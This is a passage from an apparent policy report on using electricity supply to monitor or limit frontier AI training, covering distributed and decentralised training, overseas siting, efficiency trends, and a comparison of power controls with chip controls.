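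The model in Epoch AI's example is much larger, with 72 trillion parameters. It trains at 23 sites in the eastern United States, each beside a gas power plant with roughly 300–800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800 km fibre network connects the sites, and each link carries 6,000 terabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. An exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, which adds at most five days to a 100-day run. The network costs about $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion cost of the data centres.

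Nobody has built such a network, and Epoch AI doubts that these power plants could provide that much capacity. But the calculation suggests that a company able to afford 10 GW of chips could also afford to connect them.

### Communicating less often

Another approach is to exchange results less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site starts with the same model and trains it separately for perhaps 100 steps. The sites then exchange the total change in their parameters, combine the changes into a new shared model, and repeat the process from that model.

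If sites training the trillion-parameter model exchanged updates of 4 bits per parameter once every 100 steps, each site would send 4 terabits every 50 minutes, an average of only 1.3 gigabits a second.

However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, which wastes some of their work. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo's developers could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing, and by a rough extrapolation, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as one.

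Later results look better. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that a Google team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2–5 gigabits a second. Models trained this way averaged 64.1% on a set of tests, compared with 64.4% for conventional training. The technical paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), reports similarly close results for models of up to 9 billion parameters. These are tiny compared with frontier models, and similar test scores don't rule out a modest loss of efficiency.

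The newer method also lets each group of chips continue when another stops. In simulations with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight separate groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single group. The actual experiments used only thousands of chips. Software that tolerates a failed site should also tolerate a site losing power, so cutting power to one of eight sites would probably slow a run without ending it.

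A training run can also use more chips when spare electricity is available. In another experiment, the Google team simulated a daily cycle in which a run always had four groups of chips and had twelve more for part of the time. The run did the same total computing in 62% of the usual time. A company could use this approach to train at sites that have enough power only at night.

### Linked campuses with one owner

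Large companies already connect their campuses. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that moves different kinds of AI work among the sites. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". This is Microsoft's own account, but Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings and that NVIDIA tested a 340-billion-parameter model on two data centres 1,000 km apart.

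Companies still have reasons to prefer one site, because links between sites can fail and each site needs its own permits and workers. Epoch AI expects companies to seek the largest single sites they can get and to link several mainly for runs above 10 GW. Runs could reach that size by 2030, since Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* forecasts that the largest runs that year will draw 4–16 GW.

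Linking campuses does little to hide them. A 300 MW site still has hundreds of cooling units, and it exceeds the 50 MW threshold in PJM's registry and in several proposed rules. Long fibre routes also need permits. But an outsider who knows about all the sites may still not know that they are training one model together.

Licensing becomes harder because each state or utility decides on only one part of the network. If one of 23 sites lost its permit, the company could continue with the other 22 and look for a replacement. Licensing the developer based on the total computing used for a model would avoid this problem, regardless of the number of sites.

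### Many small sites with different owners

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish "distributed" training, which runs on several large clusters, from "decentralised" training, which runs over the ordinary internet on computers that belong to many people. They say that policy debates often confuse the two.

| Run | Parameters | Computers | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
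| NVIDIA's long-distance test | 340 billion | Two data centres | One |
| Google's DiLoCo test, 2026 | 12 billion | Data centres in four regions | One |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each | Several, approved in advance |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | About 20 contributors at a time | Many, open to anyone |
| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 330 contributors in total | Many, open to anyone |

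*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training run as the largest of its kind. Each contributor trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. To keep this exchange short, each contributor sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded them to two bits, and saved the remainder for later rounds.

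The usual estimate for training computation is six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. With 1.1 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 7.2 × 10¹⁰ × 1.1 × 10¹² ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations,

about a thousandth of the total for Grok 4, which was already eight months old when the results came out. Twenty contributors with one eight-GPU server each would together draw only about 0.3 MW.

*Agora* (2026) describes Pluralis-8B, which was trained with less compute and on equipment that was much more ordinary. Most contributors had consumer GPUs, and they joined and left throughout the 40-day run. The training was 63% as efficient as conventional training on H100s.

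Epoch AI found that the computing used in the largest decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because volunteers and small companies would have to assemble a huge amount of hardware. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, 4% of the amount used to train Grok 4.

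Power and cooling are nearly useless for finding contributors to distributed training runs. A server that draws 14.5 kW doesn't stand out from above, and a gaming computer in a bedroom is even harder to notice. Regulators also have no single operator to license, and new contributors can replace any who leave. At least 70 contributors took part in Covenant-72B over the whole run, though usually only about 17 had their work counted in each round.

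A government would still have some ways to intervene. Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged results through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and each was expected to have at least eight B200 chips, which are expensive and subject to export controls. Kryś and colleagues also conclude that export controls remain relevant to both kinds of training.

### Twenty medium-sized sites

The harder case for regulators lies between these two. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s split across 20 data centres, with 5,000 in each. At 40% utilisation, and ignoring losses from splitting the work, together they could do 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days. Each site would need only about 6 MW of IT power, and detection from images starts to become unreliable below 10 MW.

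Each site would also have only a tenth of the computing speed that required companies to report a cluster under President Biden's revoked order. All 20 sites together would have twice that speed, but the threshold applied to each data centre separately. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit.

Lower thresholds would help. The EU's energy reports and the proposed American survey would in principle cover 6 MW sites, but neither would show that the sites were working together. A cloud company's records might show this, but only if the developer rented all 20 sites from that company or regulators could combine records from several companies.

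Split training is a less urgent problem for now because few companies can pay for frontier training. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments should still be able to track who trains frontier models. A company with 100,000 chips has suppliers, lenders and employees, even if it has no single large campus.

### Which countries have the power?

A developer who can't get power at home might build abroad. The table combines a comparison by Phillips-Robins and colleagues with Epoch AI's figures on national power supply. The last column shows 30 GW, the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate for all American AI data centres in late 2027, as a share of each country's average generation.

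| Place | Share of world AI computing, 2025 | Months from approval to first operation | 30 GW as a share of average generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 75% | 24 | 5% |
| China | Not given | Not modelled | 2.5% |
| United Arab Emirates | Not given | 22 | Not given |
| European Union | Under 5% | 42 in Germany | 50% in France |
| United Kingdom | Not given | 34 | 90% |

The times are rough medians for a 100 MW site in a favourable part of each country. They average grid connections with faster on-site generation and exclude early planning and permits, so a gigawatt campus could take much longer.

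China has the most spare grid capacity, but its known AI sites are small and its own chips do much less computing per megawatt, so electricity is probably not its main constraint. Europe currently has neither spare grid capacity nor large AI sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site.

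The UAE builds slightly faster than the United States, and Gulf states offer developers energy and capital. But the 2026 war with Iran made the region riskier, and Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate site there. The UAE ranks first of the ten countries in the Carnegie model, but falls to sixth in a scenario with a year's delay, higher shipping costs and expensive war insurance.

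### Would a limit reduce computing or move it?

Small delays can change which country looks best. In the Carnegie model, the United States ranks second as a location for a 100 MW data centre, but an extra year's delay would put it fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. The delay would reduce the site's lifetime value by about 5.5%. A company with two similar offers might well choose the other location to avoid that loss. Some developers are reportedly already choosing Belgium over Germany because Germany's grid connections are slow.

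During Singapore's pause on new data centres, developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the border, and it has since become one of the region's largest data-centre clusters. Johor's cheaper land and power also attracted them, so the pause doesn't explain all of that growth.

Moving the whole American build-out would be much harder than moving a few sites. If a limit displaced 10 GW, that demand would equal about 17% of France's average generation or 30% of Britain's. Several countries would have to share it, and most of them build more slowly. Their local grids could also be a problem. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects that data-centre demand in Ireland could approach half of generating capacity by 2030, although its method relies partly on a language model's reading of company and media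 texts.

An American power limit would therefore probably delay computing while companies looked for other sites, and then move part of it abroad. Factories would still produce as many chips, and manufacturers would sell them to whoever could power them. If the United States also refused export licences for the displaced chips, less of the computing could move. Without those refusals, or an agreement among the main host countries, a limit could leave total computing only slightly lower and put more of it outside American jurisdiction.

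### Data centres in orbit and under the sea

Some companies want to avoid land and grid limits altogether by putting data centres in orbit. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one H100 in November 2025, and Google has announced plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Space has no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. At 60 °C, an ideal panel radiates about 1.4 kW per square metre from its two sides, so a gigawatt data centre would need at least 0.7 square kilometres of radiators, as well as several square kilometres of solar panels. Operators would also need launch and radio licences.

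Undersea data centres have a longer history. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland from 2018 to 2020, and a Chinese project near Shanghai has a planned capacity of 24 MW. Seawater removes the need for outdoor cooling equipment, but the electricity usually comes from land by cable. For now, neither type of project is close to replacing a gigawatt campus.

### Why inference spreads more easily

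Inference is easier to move than training because each copy of a finished model can run on its own. A trillion-parameter model stored at eight bits per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits in the memory of a single B300 server. An operator could put a thousand copies on one campus or spread them across a thousand buildings.

Users would hardly notice if a model ran in a distant data centre. Epoch AI calculates that a signal from Texas takes about 0.05 seconds to reach Tokyo, while a model needs around ten seconds to write 1,000 words. Laws that require companies to keep data in a particular country may restrict where models run more than this delay does.

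*Beyond Training* (2026) warns that many small inference sites could together rival a large one while each is too small to detect. Some networks divide a single request among computers in different places. A power limit aimed at large campuses could therefore miss much of a dangerous model's use, particularly if anyone can download the model.

Inference is also becoming part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, and the training software adjusts the model to favour the successful ones. Sites can produce these attempts with little communication between them, and can use a version of the model that is a few steps old. In INTELLECT-2, a run with more than 800 contributors, producing the attempts used four times as much computing as the training itself, according to Epoch AI. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning, a smaller share of their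 computing has to be in one place.

### How efficiency lowers the power needed

Developers need less power each year to reach the same capability, even without splitting training or moving it abroad, because chips and training methods improve. Covenant-72B scored about as well on several standard tests as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model, using a little under 60% as much training computation. The comparison is imperfect because the two models used different data, but Covenant-72B was also at a disadvantage because it was trained over the internet.

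Suppose computing per watt keeps growing by 43% a year, as the records for the largest sites imply, and better methods halve the required computation every year (an assumption for this example). The power needed to train a model of fixed capability in a fixed time would then fall by a factor of 2.86 a year.

| Years later | Power for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 MW |
| 1 | 350 MW |
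| 2 | 122 MW |
| 3 | 43 MW |
| 5 | 5 MW |

After three years, the site would be below the 50 MW threshold used in many power rules. After five, analysts might not recognise it in a satellite image. Slower progress would only postpone those dates.

Frontier developers use most of these gains to train better models, so their power demand keeps rising. Epoch AI found that the power needed to train a frontier model had more than doubled every year. A government that monitors gigawatt sites could therefore still see where the most advanced models are trained, but it could miss other developers matching the capabilities of earlier models at smaller sites.

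## Is power a better point of control than chips?

Developers can get around a power limit by splitting a training run, building abroad or waiting for more efficient hardware. Chip controls leak too, because buyers can smuggle chips or rent them from a cloud company in another country. The case for using power has four premises:

1. Developing the most capable AI models takes a large amount of computing.
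2. That computing takes a large, steady supply of electricity.
3. A developer can get such a supply only with approvals and equipment from parties that a government can identify.
4. A government can make those parties report what they know, or refuse to serve the developer.

If all four are true, a government can monitor or limit advanced AI through its electricity.

### Does advanced AI need so much computing?

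The most capable models need a large amount of compute. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that renting enough chips for 10²⁶ operations would cost about $100 million, far more than a university laboratory could pay.

Some dangerous abilities may need much less computation. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and Sastry and colleagues worry that later biological models could help someone identify new pathogens. At 40% utilisation, one GB200 rack could do 10²³ operations in about eight days, drawing roughly as much power as 120 homes. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than for other models. A rule based on electricity use couldn't do the same, because a single rack draws too little power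 to stand out.

Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still come from a few developers as long as more computing power keeps improving them. This answers the objection only for dangers that appear first in those models.

### Does the computing need large, steady power?

A developer short of power could train for longer at a smaller site. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, or IFP, a Washington think tank, calculated how far this could go. Once a run lasts more than about 14 months, the developer would do better to start later with improved chips and software. A run of that length needs 4.4 times less computing speed than one of 95 days, the time OpenAI took to train GPT-4. Perfect use of every chip, which is almost impossible, would save another factor of 2.5. The two together give

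4.4 × 2.5 = 11.

The computing behind frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so an 11-fold saving would make up for only about 18 months of growth.

A more serious objection is that a developer could split a training run across several sites, so that no single site needs the full power supply. The total would still be large, though, and a regulator who could add up the power supplied to all of one company's sites would see it.

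The supply doesn't have to be perfectly steady either. According to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025), the study that found room on the American grid for 76 GW of flexible demand also found room for 126 GW if the new users accepted a curtailment rate of 1%. A developer who can pause some work therefore has more places to build.

### Can a government identify the suppliers?

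Gas turbines are the best example of concentrated supply. Epoch AI reports that three manufacturers, GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi Heavy, hold about 85% of the market. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, is similarly concentrated, since only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce it.

But turbines also power homes and factories. GE Vernova says data centres and AI account for only a small portion of its orders, so a government that restricted turbine sales would mostly delay other customers. Siemens and Mitsubishi Heavy, which also make turbines, are based outside the United States. A determined buyer can avoid the queue for new turbines, as xAI did when it had a gas plant taken apart overseas and shipped to America.

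Transformers are scarce too. Zhou, citing Bloomberg, reports in *US AI expansion hit by power shortages* that delivery took 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can now take up to five years. China holds some of the leverage this scarcity creates. American imports of high-power Chinese transformers rose from fewer than 1,500 in 2022 to more than 8,000 in 2025, so Beijing could delay American data centres by restricting equipment exports, much as Washington restricts chip exports.

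However, a government can find or stop a site even if no supplier is scarce. A gigawatt campus needs land and nearly always a power line or a gas pipeline, and the developer can't hide or move any of these. The premise that the parties are identifiable is therefore sound, even though there are too many of them for a government to control the whole supply.

### Can those parties report or refuse?

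Gas can free a campus from the grid, but the developer may still need a regulator to approve the pipeline, and a refusal can damage the project. State regulators in New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve Project Jupiter, an Oracle data centre, according to The Week's *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom*. Oracle then issued a force majeure notice, which a company uses to protect itself when events outside its control may stop it from meeting a contract.

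The main difficulty is legal, because American energy and environmental agencies can refuse approval only on grounds in the laws they administer, which rarely include AI risk. Legislators could change those laws, and China already ties some electricity subsidies to the chips a data centre uses. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offer electricity subsidies of up to 50% to large data centres that use domestic chips.

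An inspector can check a chip's make by looking at it. A utility would find it much harder to enforce a condition about which models the chips train, because its meters measure only electricity.

Power is therefore a useful point of control for a fairly narrow purpose. A government can use it to find most new frontier-scale sites on its own territory and, with the right law, delay them, but it gains little control over small dangerous models or what a running site computes.

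### Chips and power on the same criteria

| Criterion | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips | Many power plants and fuels, but usually one local utility |
| Substitutes | Older or less capable chips | Grid power, gas, fuel cells, solar, or several smaller sites |
| Ease of counting | Easy at the factory, harder after resale | Easy at a known meter, but hard to convert into computing |
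| Warning time | About three months from sale to use | Often several years |
| Effect on running sites | Little at first, because owners keep their chips | Immediate, unless backup generators take over |
| Harm to other users | Small if rules cover only data-centre AI chips | Stops every user of a site and may disturb the grid |
| Tie to a place | Weak, because owners can move or resell chips | Strong, because lines and substations stay where they are |

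AI chips are easy to separate from other products. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 they made up less than 1% of high-end chips and fewer than one in 400,000 chips of any kind. A rule about large electricity users would be far less precise. Works in Progress's *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* reports that the biggest American battery factories draw 115 MW and that the first phase of TSMC's Arizona plant will draw 200 MW. A rule for every load above 100 MW would cover both unless it exempted them.

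China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips, so extra power stations wouldn't close the gap between Huawei's chip output and Nvidia's. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which American export controls restrict, holds back Huawei's production. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

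But a government can quickly give this advantage away. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. However, Sastry and colleagues warn that strict controls encourage China to build its own supply chain, over which Washington would have no influence.

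Unlike controls on chips, US authority over American substations can't limit computing in China, but it also doesn't weaken as Chinese chip factories improve.

Controls on power and chips also work well together. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and power records could help check the destination. For example, 100,000 GB300 chips need about 228 MW of IT power. If a buyer ordered that many for a site with a 50 MW grid connection and no generators, an inspector would have good reason to ask where the rest were going.

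Controlling chips is the better way to decide who gets large-scale computing, especially abroad. Power gives earlier warning, and if a running site's chips have no remote controls, only cutting its power can stop it.

### Does power limit AI growth at all?

A government gains more leverage from electricity if developers can't easily get it. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Works in Progress quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman saying much the same. Their companies would all benefit from faster approvals, so their statements are weaker evidence than how long new power plants wait for a grid connection. The median wait rose from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023.

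IFP was also pessimistic around late 2024. It cited forecasts that American generation would grow by only 30 GW by 2030, while AI data centres worldwide might need more than 130 GW of extra power.

Epoch AI disagrees. It argues that American electricity supply stopped growing because demand did, citing inflation-adjusted prices that have barely changed in twenty years. It expects AI in the United States to need 30–80 GW by 2030, and tests whether the country could supply 100 GW. GE Vernova and Siemens alone plan to make more than 200 GW of gas turbines by 2030. Solar panels might support another 40 GW of data centres, and flexible grid connections could add more.

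Epoch AI also argues that AI companies can afford to pay more for power. Chips cost about ten times as much as power at a frontier data centre, so a company could pay triple for electricity and still spend much more on chips. Epoch AI concludes that power shortages will probably add months, not years, to construction.

American buyers may get only part of the 200 GW of turbines, because the manufacturers sell worldwide and each earns roughly 20–40% of its revenue in the United States. At that share, American buyers would receive 40–80 GW. Grid planners would count on only about 80% of that at peak demand, leaving 32–64 GW for every new use in the country. Epoch AI's conclusion therefore depends on the other sources, and on AI companies outbidding other customers. AI companies can probably afford to do this, but the other customers would then wait longer or pay more.

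Power can also leave a lot of room for growth even if it is the first limit developers reach. In 2024, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, another Epoch AI analysis, projected that power would run short before chip manufacturing did. It still estimated that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 400 times the size of Grok 4's, would be possible by 2030.

The best evidence of delays in 2026 comes from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected power constraints and possible equipment shortages to delay 30–50% of the year's data centre projects (Semafor, *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages*, 2026). In 2025, 26% of the 110 projects due to open were late. Sims reports in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays* that American projects totalling at least 16 GW were due by the end of 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction.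 Since construction usually takes 12 to 18 months, more than half of the 16 GW could be late.

Those figures don't isolate the effect of power. TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* also cites chip shortages and local opposition as causes. A count of delayed projects treats a three-month delay the same as a three-year one. Meanwhile, the largest sites have kept growing fast, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

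There is less evidence of chips standing idle. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast in late 2025 that he had chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in because too few sites with power were ready, but he didn't say how many. The Week quotes a prediction by Bloomberg columnist Chris Bryant that AI companies could end up with "too many chips and not enough operable server farms".

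Juan Arismendi-Zambrano of University College Dublin says in Live Science's *Computing power is no longer the AI bottleneck* that the shortages are mainly local and come from building large sites so fast. Most of this evidence fits his view. If he is right, refusing power will delay a developer most where there are few alternatives nearby. Reforms that speed up connections would make refusals less effective, because a developer could recover from one more quickly.

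### Build faster, slow down or stay out

IFP wants the United States to build AI data centres faster and make them more secure. It argues that the US government will have less oversight of powerful models if companies train them abroad, and that American intelligence agencies can more easily protect sites at home. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers the American lead fragile because of limited grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition.

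One practical advantage of IFP's plan is that developers who want faster approval have a reason to accept security conditions. Without those conditions, companies may underinvest in security, because spending on it puts them behind their rivals while much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on other people. But the plan would also increase the total amount of computing, and secure buildings don't make the models inside them safe.

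People who want to slow AI could limit its electricity supply without waiting for an international agreement. Texas stopped new connections within a day, and the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill would halt data centre construction nationwide. But chip factories would keep running, so companies could stockpile chips and might bring a lot of computing online at once when the limit ended.

Detailed plans for limiting AI generally focus on chips and training runs rather than power. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would ban training runs above a fixed size, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Two would cap chip production, but none would cap electricity supply. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) suggests that governments could also change the pace of AI development by buying a large reserve of computing and releasing more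 or less of it.

There is also a good case for keeping energy regulators out of AI policy. They know how to keep power reliable and set fair prices, but they have no particular expertise in judging AI models. A utility that could refuse customers because of what they compute might later refuse a newspaper or a political party.

Still, energy regulators can't be entirely neutral about AI. FERC named leadership in the global AI race as one reason for its June 2026 orders, so it was already using energy policy to help AI grow. As a reasonable compromise, energy agencies could share the size, location and schedule of large sites with an agency that understands AI. That agency would make any decision about models, under a law that says when it may act. Energy regulators would then judge only whether a shutdown was safe for the grid.

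### Who gains, and who could abuse the power?

A freeze on new connections would protect companies that already have large sites, by making their capacity more valuable and shutting out new companies. First-time developers account for almost half of planned American data centre capacity, according to Bryant. Some may never deliver what they promise, but a freeze would also stop the capable ones.

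Licensing could have a similar effect. Sastry and colleagues warn of regulatory capture, in which companies use the state's power for their own ends. A large company can afford lawyers, collateral and security staff, so it might support expensive conditions that a smaller rival couldn't meet. A high threshold would exempt most small companies, but not one trying to catch up with the largest.

Officials could also abuse this control. An official who wanted to punish a company for its politics could delay its permit and blame noise or the grid, and the company would struggle to prove the real reason. If sites had equipment for shutting them down remotely, an attacker who took control of it could disconnect several gigawatts at once.

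Heim and colleagues write that "some things are better ungoverned" and propose limits on any control over computing. They would restrict what information regulators can demand, let courts review decisions, and reserve advance controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards. For most other harms, they think penalties after the event are appropriate.

Court review protects some companies better than others. A new developer with one site and a large loan might go bankrupt during a year's delay, before a judge ruled on its appeal. Amazon or Microsoft could move the work to another campus while it waited for a ruling.
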